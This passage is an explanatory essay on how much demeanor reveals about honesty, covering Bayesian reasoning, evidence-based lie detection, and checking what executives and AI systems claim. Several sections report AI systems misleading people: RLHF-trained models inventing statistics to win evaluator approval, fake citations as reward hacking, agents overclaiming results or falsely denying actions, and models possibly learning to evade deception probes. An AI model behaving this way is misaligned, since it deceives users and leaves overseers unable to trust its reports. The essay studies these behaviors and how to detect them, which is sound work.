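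Training the model made evaluators approve more of its answers, by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the answers became barely more correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the specialized ratings, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the Chatbot Arena votes, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. Evaluators put in as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and students spent slightly longer testing the trained model's programs.

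After training, the models' wrong answers were harder to catch with a quick check. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end up defending the other. Trained models argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. In one example, a trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. Programs written by trained models were harder to read, so students relied on running a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed.

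In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. They said these bugs may account for a large part of the findings. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The size of the 2024 effects now looks unreliable. But in the full post on ICLR's blog, they say they do not dispute the general point that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. The GPT-4o update of 2025 and the warmth experiments support that point without depending on the disputed code, though they concern agreement and tone more than skill at arguing for wrong answers.

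Fake citations are a cleaner case to study, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats the 2024 experiment as its closest predecessor. An answer with invented references seems the same as a properly sourced one until somebody looks the references up. That is slow, and collecting people's preferences for training usually doesn't involve this check. A model could therefore learn to invent references without any aim to deceive, because a rater who never looks them up will reward an invented one as readily as a real one.

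## How much an impression of honesty is worth

People judge honesty from manner slightly better than chance, so an impression of honesty is some evidence that a speaker is honest. How much it should change a listener's mind depends on both the accuracy of such judgments and what the listener believed beforehand.

### From accuracy to belief

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, is simplest when written with odds:

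odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a viewer thinks an executive's claim is 70% likely to be true, which is odds of .70/.30, or 2.33. The viewer then watches the executive make the claim and finds him honest. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that impression is if the claim is true than if it is false. In Bond and DePaulo's review, observers called 61% of truths honest. They caught 47% of lies and called the other 53% honest, so the ratio is .61/.53, or 1.15.

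- The new odds are 2.33 × 1.15 = 2.69.
- As a probability, that is 2.69/(1 + 2.69), or 73%.

If the executive seems deceptive instead, the ratio is .39/.47, or 0.83. The odds fall to 1.94 and the probability to 66%. So the executive's manner can raise the viewer's probability by at most three points or lower it by at most four.

These figures hardly depend on the method of averaging. Bond and DePaulo also calculated how often observers judged correctly in studies with equal numbers of truths and lies, and applying the same steps to those results gives 73% and 65%. An impression of honesty was worth even less in Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's *Why Don't People Lie More?* (2025). In that study, 100 students each recorded two 30-second videos, one describing a real news story and one describing a story they had made up. Observers, who were paid for correct guesses, believed 56% of the true videos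 and 52% of the false ones. That ratio of 1.08 would raise 70% to less than 72%. The students had expected observers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones, which would have raised 70% to 75%.

For chatbots, the best figure comes from RogueAI, the detective game in which one of two chatbots may lie. Players started from even odds and picked the deceiver 56.6% of the time, so a pick has a likelihood ratio of .566/.434, or 1.30, with a margin of error from about 1.07 to 1.59. If other evidence had already made one chatbot 70% likely to be the deceiver, a player picking it would raise that to 75%. Candussio and colleagues found that players put nearly the same questions to both chatbots in 65% of games, and that this didn't detectably improve their picks. Someone using a single chatbot can't make that comparison. The same skill applied to one chatbot at a time gives about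 55% accuracy and a ratio of about 1.2.

### Ten interviews

A viewer who has found the executive sincere in all ten interviews they have seen may feel almost sure of him. If the ten impressions were independent evidence, the viewer could multiply the odds by 1.15 ten times. The combined ratio would be about 4, and a probability of 70% would become about 90%.

Multiplying is valid only if each interview gives a new, independent impression. If each speaker's manner never changes, then 61% of truthful speakers seem honest in every interview, and so do 53% of liars. The probability of ten honest impressions is then .61 for a truthful speaker and .53 for a liar. The ratio is still 1.15, so the viewer should still be 73% confident that the speaker is truthful.

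Real speakers fall in between. If impressions from any two interviews have a correlation of ρ after allowing for whether the speaker is lying, then *n* matching impressions are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of .5, ten interviews are worth 1.8 and raise 70% to about 75%, while a hundred are worth just under two.

Researchers disagree about how stable a person's manner is. Volz and colleagues found that manner depended far more on the statement than on the speaker, which would make the interviews more independent. But their observers believed 71% of truths and 69% of lies, a ratio of only 1.03. Ten fully independent impressions of that quality would raise a 70% probability that someone is honest to 76%.

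Familiarity helps a little. In 21 experimental comparisons that Bond and DePaulo collected, observers who had seen the speaker before were right 55.9% of the time, against 52.3% for those who hadn't. Across the wider literature, observers also believed familiar speakers more often, so some of the viewer's growing confidence may come only from familiarity.

The calculation also assumes that the executive is either truthful in all ten interviews or lying in all ten. Someone who is honest about nine subjects and deceptive about one will mostly leave honest impressions, and those reveal little about the tenth subject. A speaker's answers over several interviews can be much more informative than his demeanor. In *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, observers who looked for evasive answers judged close to 90% of suspects correctly.

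### A million viewers

Agreement among a large audience can be weaker evidence of a speaker's honesty than it seems, because people who watch the same interview see the same face and hear the same voice. If 1,001 viewers each had a 54% chance of being right, independently of one another, their majority verdict would be right 99% of the time. But Mercier and Claidière point out in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* that averaging and voting work because opinions are diverse and independent.

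In the first experiment in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, observers agreed closely about which speakers were believable. Reliability, usually scored from 0 to 1, is how consistently a set of judgments separates one person from another. It was .94 for how believable the speakers were and .15 for how skilled the observers were. The observers were right only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and only 19% of the time about the most misleading speaker. The speakers used a foreign language, but this level of agreement is typical.

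A large audience cancels out the quirks of individual viewers, so it measures a speaker's manner precisely, but it can't make that manner a better sign of honesty. Scientific American's *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport* reports that researchers found no improvement in lie detection when they pooled the separate judgments of few or many people. Groups improved only when their members talked to each other, and the gains were small and variable.

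Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues, in *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, had 200 people judge written holiday stories, half of them invented, and then revise their verdicts after reading other people's verdicts and reasons. Accuracy rose from about 65% to 68%, and whether people read one other verdict or thirteen made no significant difference. The researchers had chosen stories that about 60% of people judge correctly, so the majority tended to be right from the start, an advantage that an audience watching a smooth liar lacks.

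### When most statements are true

Laboratory studies mostly use equal numbers of lies and truths, and Levine warns that conclusions about accuracy don't carry over to other mixtures. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues confirmed in three experiments with 568 participants that accuracy rises in a straight line as honest messages become more common, both for people taking part in the conversation and for onlookers. The table applies Bond and DePaulo's rates to four mixtures.

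| Share of statements that are true | Accuracy of believing everything | Accuracy of judging by manner | Chance of truth if the speaker seems honest | Chance of truth if the speaker seems deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 33% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 54% | 53% | 45% |
| 70% | 70% | 57% | 73% | 66% |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | 91% | 88% |

When nine statements in ten are true, a speaker who seems deceptive is still telling the truth 88% of the time. Calling that speaker a liar is therefore usually wrong, which is why judging by manner is so much less accurate than believing every statement. With these rates, manner should change an observer's best guess only if the starting probability that the statement is true was between about 46% and 55%.

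The starting probability therefore matters much more than the impression, and it can vary widely with incentives. In another experiment by Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, students chose whether to describe a real news story or invent one. When both choices paid $10, 90% chose the truth, but only 18% did when inventing a story paid $20. The odds of truth fell from 9 to about 0.22, a 41-fold change, whereas watching the speaker changes the odds by a factor of about 1.15. The students had the researchers' permission to lie, so incentives probably matter less in ordinary life, but their effect would have to be far smaller to match that of watching the speaker.

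The students were also more honest when they had to be convincing. When the invented story paid $20 only if an observer believed it, 67% told the truth. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia think this is partly because people wrongly expect the truth to be more persuasive. That mistake may keep many people honest, but a practiced speaker who has learned how easily people believe lies would no longer have that reason to tell the truth.

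### When everyone seems honest

The ratio of 1.15 also depends on speakers not having been selected for seeming honest. Boards and investors may select for this when they choose a chief executive, and media training may make executives seem more honest still. Suppose that 96% of truthful executives and 95% of deceptive ones seem honest. The ratio is then .96/.95, or 1.01, and an honest impression raises the probability that an executive is truthful from 70% to 70.2%. As both rates approach 100%, the ratio approaches 1 and the impression provides almost no evidence. An executive who seemed deceptive would still provide some evidence (.04/.05, or 0.8), but viewers would rarely see one.

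The ratio can fall below 1 if, as Graham suggests, people with an honest manner lie more. In the hiring example, if 80% of dishonest candidates and 70% of honest ones seemed sincere, the ratio would be 0.875, and seeming sincere would lower the probability that a candidate is honest from 70% to 67%.

Training can do the same to a chatbot. If a chatbot sounds equally assured in right and wrong answers, its tone has a ratio of exactly 1, however reassuring it is. A user who trusts an answer because of its tone is relying on a tone the chatbot would have used even if the answer were wrong.

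### The costs of the two errors

How sure someone needs to be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *L* be the loss from trusting a liar and *H* the loss from distrusting an honest speaker. If *p* is the probability that the speaker is honest, trusting costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average and distrusting costs *pH*. Trust is the better choice when

*p*/(1 − *p*) > *L*/*H*

Trusting a speaker makes sense only if the odds of honesty exceed the ratio of the loss from trusting a liar to the loss from distrusting an honest speaker. An observer who starts 70% confident that the speaker is honest has odds of 2.33, which an honest impression raises to 2.69 and a deceptive one lowers to 1.94. So the impression should affect the decision only if the ratio of the losses is between 1.94 and 2.69.

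Few real decisions fall in that range. Believing a colleague's false story about a weekend usually does almost no harm, so the listener should believe the colleague whatever their manner. If a chatbot claims that a contract has no termination clause, and relying on a false claim would do fifty times as much harm as doubting a true one, the user needs to be 98% sure, and a calm tone can't justify that much confidence. Levine similarly advises in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that people save suspicion for situations where lies are common or seriously harmful.

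The harm from distrusting honest people is easy to overlook because it often falls on someone other than the person who misjudged them. Police misread Amanda Knox, and she spent four years in prison. The public could also be harmed if, for instance, people dismissed a sincere warning about AI as marketing because the executive who gave it seemed too polished. Honest speakers overestimate how often people will believe them, so Gneezy and Serra-Garcia suggest they may do too little to make their statements credible.

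### Weak evidence is still evidence

A ratio of 1.15 is still more than 1, so a rational person should take the impression into account, which under Bayes' rule raises 70% to 73%. Ignoring it entirely would also be a mistake, though a small one.

People tend to treat weak evidence as stronger than it is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked how likely it was that the card came from each deck. People reacted to a card from nearly identical decks as if it were about twice as informative as it was, but they moved their estimates too little when the decks were very different. Basketball fans estimating a team's chance of winning similarly overreacted to baskets early in the game and underreacted to late ones.

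An observer who is right 54% of the time is like someone drawing from a deck with 54% spades, which is well inside the range where people overreacted. If the observer treats the impression as twice as strong as it is, they in effect count it twice, which gives a ratio of 1.32 and a belief of 76%. That error is modest, but someone who also counts ten interviews as independent reaches about 97%, when the evidence might justify 73% to 76%. Nobody has run this experiment with impressions of honesty. But Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact most when they are unsure how strong the evidence is, and few viewers know how little a sincere manner proves.

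### What averages can't show about one person

The ratio varies with the situation, and 1.15 is an average over thousands of speakers and many kinds of lie. Bond and DePaulo estimated that, after allowing for chance, accuracy varies between studies with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points. Accuracies one standard deviation below and above the 54% average give ratios of just under 1 and about 1.4.

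Individual speakers may vary more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two equally common kinds of speaker. Observers believe 72% of the first kind's truths and 42% of their lies, and 50% of the second kind's truths and 64% of their lies. The averages are the familiar 61% and 53%. But if an observer starts out 70% confident that a statement is true, an impression of honesty should raise that confidence to 80% for the first kind and lower it to 65% for the second. Levine's research on mismatched speakers suggests that the second kind exists, and he notes that a cue that reveals one person's lies may mean nothing, or the opposite, in another.

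Graham compares this to height. Men are taller than women on average, but the taller of two strangers isn't necessarily a man, and height is a far better guide to sex than any known cue is to lying. If nothing else is known about a speaker, the average is the right figure to use, but it may be wrong for that speaker.

In principle, a viewer could measure one executive's ratio by judging many of his statements and then finding out which were true. If the executive were exactly average, the viewer would need about 600 true statements and 600 lies to have an 80% chance of showing, by the usual statistical standard, that his manner carried any information. With that many proven lies, the viewer could judge his honesty from his record and wouldn't need to study his manner.

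## Evidence that works better than manner

### How people find out about lies

People usually discover lies from evidence, often long after the lie was told. In 2002, Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and colleagues asked students to remember a lie they had caught and explain how they caught it. The students named 266 clues, and only 22 concerned how the liar had behaved while lying. Nearly all the others were things like physical evidence, reports from other people, confessions, and conflicts with what the student already knew.

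*How People Really Suspect Lies* (Masip and Sánchez, 2019) combined these answers with those from three later samples and found that about 82% of the clues were not behavioral. The share ranged from 91% among Park's students to 50% in a group of 22 members of the public, so the average is only a rough guide.

Sánchez and Masip (2020) found the opposite balance in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?* They asked 70 students how people can detect lies, and then how they had detected lies themselves. Students who described one particular lie gave an average of 3.1 behavioral cues and 1.8 clues of other kinds. But their answers to the general question had averaged 4.8 behavioral cues and 0.3 other clues, so remembering a real case moved them some way from the popular belief that liars' behavior gives them away.

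Old memories may be unreliable, so Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, had 25 students report each lie they noticed over ten weeks. The students reported 67 lies and had suspected nothing before discovering 41 of them. The researchers give the example of a woman whose boyfriend sees a photo of her at a Saturday party after she told him she would be studying all weekend. About 83% of the clues that revealed these 41 lies were not behavioral. When students suspected a lie first, they both watched the speaker and looked for facts, but 14 of the 19 methods they rated most useful were aimed at facts.

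These studies include only lies that somebody noticed. The students in the diary study noticed about one a month each, and they probably heard many more. If a lie leaves no document or witness, the victim may never learn of it, so the 82% doesn't mean that evidence exposes most lies. The researchers also didn't confirm that the reported lies were lies, so a student who "caught" someone by their nervous manner may have been wrong.

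Manner plays a larger part in raising suspicion than in exposing lies. In one of the studies that Masip and Sánchez reanalyzed, behavior made up 38% of the clues that had raised suspicion but 14% of those that had exposed a lie. A viewer who feels uneasy about an executive could therefore treat that as a reason to check what the executive said. Honest people with an awkward manner would be checked more often than others, but a check can clear them.

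### What background knowledge adds

In experiments, observers also judge honesty more accurately when they know something about the situation. The table compares their accuracy with and without this knowledge. The first two rows come from Sánchez and colleagues' summary of earlier work, and the last from Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015).

| What observers also knew | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
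|---|---|---|
| Facts about the situation (Blair, Levine and Shaw, eight experiments) | 57% | 75% |
| What the speaker stood to gain by lying (Bond, Howard and colleagues) | 51% | 76% |
| The setting, because the interviews were about their own campus | Near 50% | 69% |

If observers who are right 75% of the time are equally accurate on truths and lies, their judgment that a speaker is honest has a likelihood ratio of .75/.25, or 3. That judgment would raise a 70% probability that a statement is true to about 88%, while an impression from manner alone raises it to 73%.

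In the experiment on incentives, another group learned the incentives without seeing the speakers and was right 97% of the time. Observers who also saw the speakers scored about 21 percentage points lower, apparently because the speakers' behavior distracted them from better information. But an executive gains from praising a product whether or not the praise is true, so knowing about the gain doesn't help a viewer judge the praise. An incentive is informative only if honest and dishonest speakers respond to it differently.

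Some background knowledge is a sense of how likely a claim is. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* reports that people who gave more weight to a claim's statistical likelihood were better at telling honest claims from dishonest ones. Participants also relied too much on their own conduct when judging others, and were more suspicious on trials in which they had lied themselves.

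### Questions that produce evidence

An interviewer can also draw out new information. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), an expert questioned students who might have cheated in the trivia game from Levine's earlier work. The expert judged all 33 interviews correctly, and 136 other students who watched the recordings were right 79.1% of the time.

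According to ScienceBlog, five federal agents then questioned more students for 3 to 17 minutes each, however they liked, and were right in 87 of 89 interviews. Untrained people who watched the recordings were right 93.6% of the time. In Levine's earlier version of the game, which used a less probing interview, viewers did only a little better than chance. Since the viewers of the agents' interviews had no special skill, the good questions must have produced answers that anyone could judge.

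These figures are too high to expect elsewhere. The interviewers knew exactly what the student might have done and when, and a journalist questioning a chief executive rarely knows that much. Even an expert who is right 91% of the time would get all 33 right only about once in 20 attempts. Asking questions is also not enough, because *Active Deception Detection* finds that merely talking to a speaker produces results similar to watching one. It recommends gathering information to check what the speaker says, prompting revealing reactions, and encouraging the speaker to admit the truth.

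Interviewers can also withhold evidence they have. Suppose the police have footage of a suspect in a shop at four o'clock. If they mention it at the start, a guilty suspect can invent an innocent reason for being there. If they first ask him to describe his afternoon, he may say he was at home, while an innocent person has little reason to leave out the shop. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often than innocent ones, and did so more when interviewers revealed it late or gradually. The smaller studies may have exaggerated some of these effects. The technique is also hard to teach. In *Strategic Use of Evidence Training*, interviewers who practiced on AI-simulated suspects did better with human ones, but their advantage over people who had only received instructions was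 not very robust.

Another approach is to ask for details that someone could check. In theory, truthful people offer such details to clear themselves, while liars prefer details that nobody can verify. Counting checkable details treats them as a cue, and *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* concludes that even combined cues can't correctly classify more than about 70% of lies and truths. Checking the details can establish much more. If a man says he paid by card at a certain restaurant, the bank's record can support or contradict him. *Verbal Lie Detection* notes that what people say can lead to facts that contradict them and that a court will accept. Levine advises investigators to collect facts before the interview and to revisit their judgment of a story as new facts arrive.

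Confessions are less conclusive than they seem. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) report that in 20–25% of cases where DNA evidence cleared a convicted person, the prosecution had a full or partial confession. An interviewer who is good at getting admissions will sometimes get false ones, so a confession also needs checking, for example by asking for a detail only the culprit would know.

### Checking what leaders say

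The same methods work on the heads of AI companies. An interviewer can ask an executive when the company first saw a particular test result, who read it and what they decided, because emails and meeting notes can contradict the answers, whereas no document can contradict his answer to whether he cares about safety. A reporter who already has an internal memo could ask for the executive's account before mentioning it. The research on this technique concerns criminal suspects, though, and an executive with lawyers can decline to answer.

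Sworn testimony adds a penalty for lying and often comes with documents that the other side has demanded. In *Musk v. Altman*, the most informative exhibits were messages and memos written years before anyone planned to show them to a jury. Such documents have their own biases, but their writers could not have shaped them to fit the trial.

#### Predictions with dates

A prediction can be scored if it has a date and a definite outcome, as in "Our next model will score above 80% on this test by June." "AI will soon transform medicine" has neither, because "soon" is not a date and "transform" is not a definite outcome.

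Suppose an executive makes ten such predictions, says he is 90% sure of each, and gets five right. The chance of getting exactly five right is about 0.15% if his predictions come true 90% of the time, and about 25% if they come true half the time. His record is therefore about 165 times more probable if he is right half the time than if he is as reliable as he says. This is much stronger evidence than an honest manner, for which the ratio is 1.15.

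The calculation treats the ten predictions as independent, but predictions about AI often aren't. If five depended on one new model arriving on schedule, a single delay could make all five wrong. The record also measures accuracy rather than sincerity, so a sincere optimist and a cynical salesman could have identical scores. But an investor deciding whether to rely on the eleventh prediction mostly needs to know how the first ten turned out.

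#### What a promise costs to break

A promise is good evidence of intent only if someone without that intent would be unlikely to make it. Let *G* be what a speaker gains by making the promise, *C* the cost of breaking it, and *q* the probability of having to pay that cost. An insincere speaker comes out ahead by making the promise whenever

*G* > *qC*

For a voluntary pledge that a company can revise on its own, *qC* comes mostly from some bad publicity. A contract with penalties raises *C*, and an outside auditor with access to the company's systems raises *q*.

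To take invented numbers, suppose 95% of sincere executives and 85% of insincere ones would sign a pledge they could break with almost no penalty. Signing it has a likelihood ratio of 1.12, about the same as an honest manner. If breaking the pledge meant a large fine, perhaps 60% of sincere executives and 15% of insincere ones would still sign, and the ratio would be 4. Refusing to sign would be weaker evidence of insincerity than signing would be of sincerity, with a ratio of .40/.85, or about 0.5, because there are honest reasons to refuse, such as worry that circumstances will change.

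Keeping a promise, like making one, is weak evidence when it requires no sacrifice, even if a company keeps a safety commitment for three years. Anthropic's promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind, for example, became informative about the company's conduct only once competition made it expensive to keep, and the company then dropped it.

#### Who chose the record

Whoever compiles a leader's record also chooses what to include, and may be biased. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, compared which of Donald Trump's statements from his first term as president different fact-checkers had covered. Of 513 statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated between half true and outright false, 77.4% also appeared in *The Washington Post*'s database of his false and misleading claims. In a sample of 100 statements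 from PolitiFact, the fact-checking site Snopes had checked only 8 and FactCheck.org only 21.

When the organizations had checked the same statement, they nearly always agreed about whether it was true. Snopes and FactCheck.org never disagreed with PolitiFact in that sample. PolitiFact's agreement with the *Post* is harder to interpret because the *Post*'s database left out statements it had found to be true, so some of the missing 22.6% could be hidden disagreements. But of 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true, only one appeared in the *Post*'s database.

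A fact-check of a single statement deserves a good deal of trust, but a count of someone's falsehoods depends heavily on which statements the counter picked. A critic can list an AI executive's failed predictions and leave out the successful ones, and an admirer can do the reverse. To compare two executives fairly, someone would have to set the rule for including statements before knowing how they turned out.

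Records can also be missing or altered. WilmerHale gave its findings about Altman orally, which left outsiders with only a short summary to check. Companies revise their safety policies, and a reader who sees only the current version may not notice that a promise was removed. Dated copies of each version make such changes visible, but they can't show what the company discussed in private.

### Checking what an AI system did

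A chatbot's user can run tests that would be impossible with an executive. The simplest is to ask questions whose answers the user already knows. Knowing the answers matters because, in Jones and colleagues' experiments, people learned to discount a bad AI adviser only when they saw the correct answers.

The test needs more questions than people might expect. Even a chatbot that is wrong 14% of the time will answer 20 questions in a row correctly about 5% of the time. The questions should also resemble the real task. Facts that a user knows offhand are often widely known, and a model will usually do better on those than on an obscure clause in a contract. A user could instead ask about something that doesn't exist, such as page 45 of a 40-page contract. If the chatbot summarizes that page, the user learns that it will describe text it never read.

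Rewording a question tests whether the answer depends on the user's apparent opinion. Someone could ask whether a contract allows early termination, then ask again in two new conversations, adding "I assume it does" in one and "I assume it doesn't" in the other. The conversations should be separate so that the chatbot can't repeat its earlier answer. An answer that changes to match the hints deserves little trust. One that stays the same counts as a belief in the MASK benchmark, but it may still be wrong every time. Levine's theory makes the same distinction for people. As Sánchez and colleagues summarize it, a story's agreement with outside facts is usually better evidence of honesty than its consistency.

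#### Reports of work

Chatbots increasingly do long tasks and then report on them, and the report can be wrong even if the work is real. In K-Bench's tests of scientific AI agents, the worst model overclaimed in more than two-thirds of assessments. Suppose researchers ask a model for a training method as good as their own unpublished one, which raises a test score by 10 points. The model runs experiments and reports a major advance, but when the researchers measure its method, the score rises by only 1.5 points.

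Someone who had only the model's report could not correct for the overstatement by studying the report's tone. The measurement shows the overstatement without anyone having to decide whether the model was lying. The model may have misread noisy experiments, or learned in training that impressive reports earn approval.

The researchers in this example know how far the model fell short because they had already solved the problem themselves. A company that asks a model to solve a new problem can't make that comparison, but it can rerun the final experiment on data the model didn't use. Everyday work is easier to check. A user can open the cited source, run the code, or look in the activity log to see whether the software opened the file.

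A log is useful only if the model can't write or edit it. Asking a model what it did, or having it summarize its own log, is no substitute for a record kept by separate software, because the model's statements can be false. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had falsely denied something it had done. Even a reliable log can show that a program opened all 40 pages of a contract, but not that the model took account of page 31 in its answer.

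### Reading a model's internal activity

Developers can also look for signs of deception inside a model. A common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognize a pattern in the numbers a model computes as it processes text. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) built probes for six small open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers set during training.

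Researchers took multiple-choice questions on subjects such as nutrition and marketing and told each model to argue for a right or wrong answer. They recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each argument and trained a probe to tell the two kinds apart. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models. They were right 70–80% of the time on models with 7 billion parameters or more, and over 90% of the time on a version trained to reason step by step.

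Boxo and colleagues point to the size of the models' internal representations to explain why the probes fail on the smallest models. Another reason may be that those models often lack information about which answer is right, which leaves the probes no internal difference to detect. If that is part of the explanation, a probe would also miss a larger model's honest mistakes, including a claim to have read a contract when nothing inside the model marks the claim as false.

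The researchers then removed the pattern that a probe had used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. In the largest models, they found nearly 100 separate patterns. So a developer can't expect to find a single signal for lying and monitor that.

The models in this study were following instructions to argue for wrong answers, which Boxo and colleagues acknowledge may not be true deception. A probe could have learned to recognize that kind of assignment, and so might miss a model that misleads a user for some other reason.

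Even a good probe will raise mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose a probe catches 90% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, and one answer in 100 is deceptive. Out of 10,000 answers, it will flag 90 deceptive ones and 990 honest ones, so only about 8% of its alarms will be correct. The probe may still be useful for choosing which answers a person should check, much as an odd manner can prompt someone to look up a fact.

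Later work has moved to larger models. Anthropic's 2026 research on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found internal patterns for emotions rather than lies, including the "surprised" pattern that rose when a user forgot to attach a contract. Developers might flag cases where this pattern rises but the model answers as if it had the file. Penalizing a model whenever a probe flags it is riskier, because the model might only learn to produce activity the probe doesn't recognize. The public can't use probes on most commercial chatbots, since only the developers can see the internal activity.

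### Can AI judge people's honesty?

AI systems can read far more than a person can, so they might judge human speakers better. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested four models on 700 statements, about half of them truthful. The statements included hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony, and interviews from Levine's cheating game. The models read transcripts and had to call each statement truthful or deceptive.

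Across 39,200 judgments, the models were right 54.6% of the time and labeled 58.3% of statements truthful. Both figures are close to those for people. If truths and lies were equally common, the models labeled about 63% of the truths and 54% of the lies truthful, a likelihood ratio of 1.17. An AI verdict of "honest" would raise a 70% probability that a statement is truthful to about 73%, the same as a human impression would.

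Markowitz and Levine also gave the models the principles of seven theories of deception to judge by. In half the runs, the models could consult passages from the theories' main publications, which made no difference to accuracy (54.5%, against 54.6% without them). Accuracy varied only slightly by theory, from 50.9% to 58.8%, but the share of statements the models called truthful varied greatly. It was 88% with Levine's truth-default theory and 32% with the theory that truthful people give checkable details. The theories seem to have changed which answer the models favored when they were unsure, without making them better at telling lies from truth.

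Levine tested his own theory along with six others, but he took no part in building the systems or calculating the results. The choice of models is a more serious limitation, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and none of the four is among the strongest available in late 2026. Accuracy also varied with the material, and on one set of cheating interviews it ranged from about 30% to 73% depending on the theory. In an earlier study that the paper cites, GPT-4o judged real court testimony with nearly 80% accuracy. That figure may reflect something particular to those trials, since the same study found accuracy only slightly above chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends.

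Stronger models might do somewhat better, as might models trained on labeled examples. Trained programs average about 74%, though they do worse on unfamiliar kinds of statement. But unlike people who discover lies in ordinary life, the models had no documents to compare with the statements and nobody to question. Markowitz and Levine note that this ruled out the two best methods, evidence and confessions.

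An AI system could be more useful with that evidence. Given ten years of an executive's interviews, company filings and court exhibits, it could search for earlier statements that conflict with a new one and quote the passages with dates. It would make mistakes, as leading models still do on questions that need several linked searches, but the user could open the two passages and compare them.
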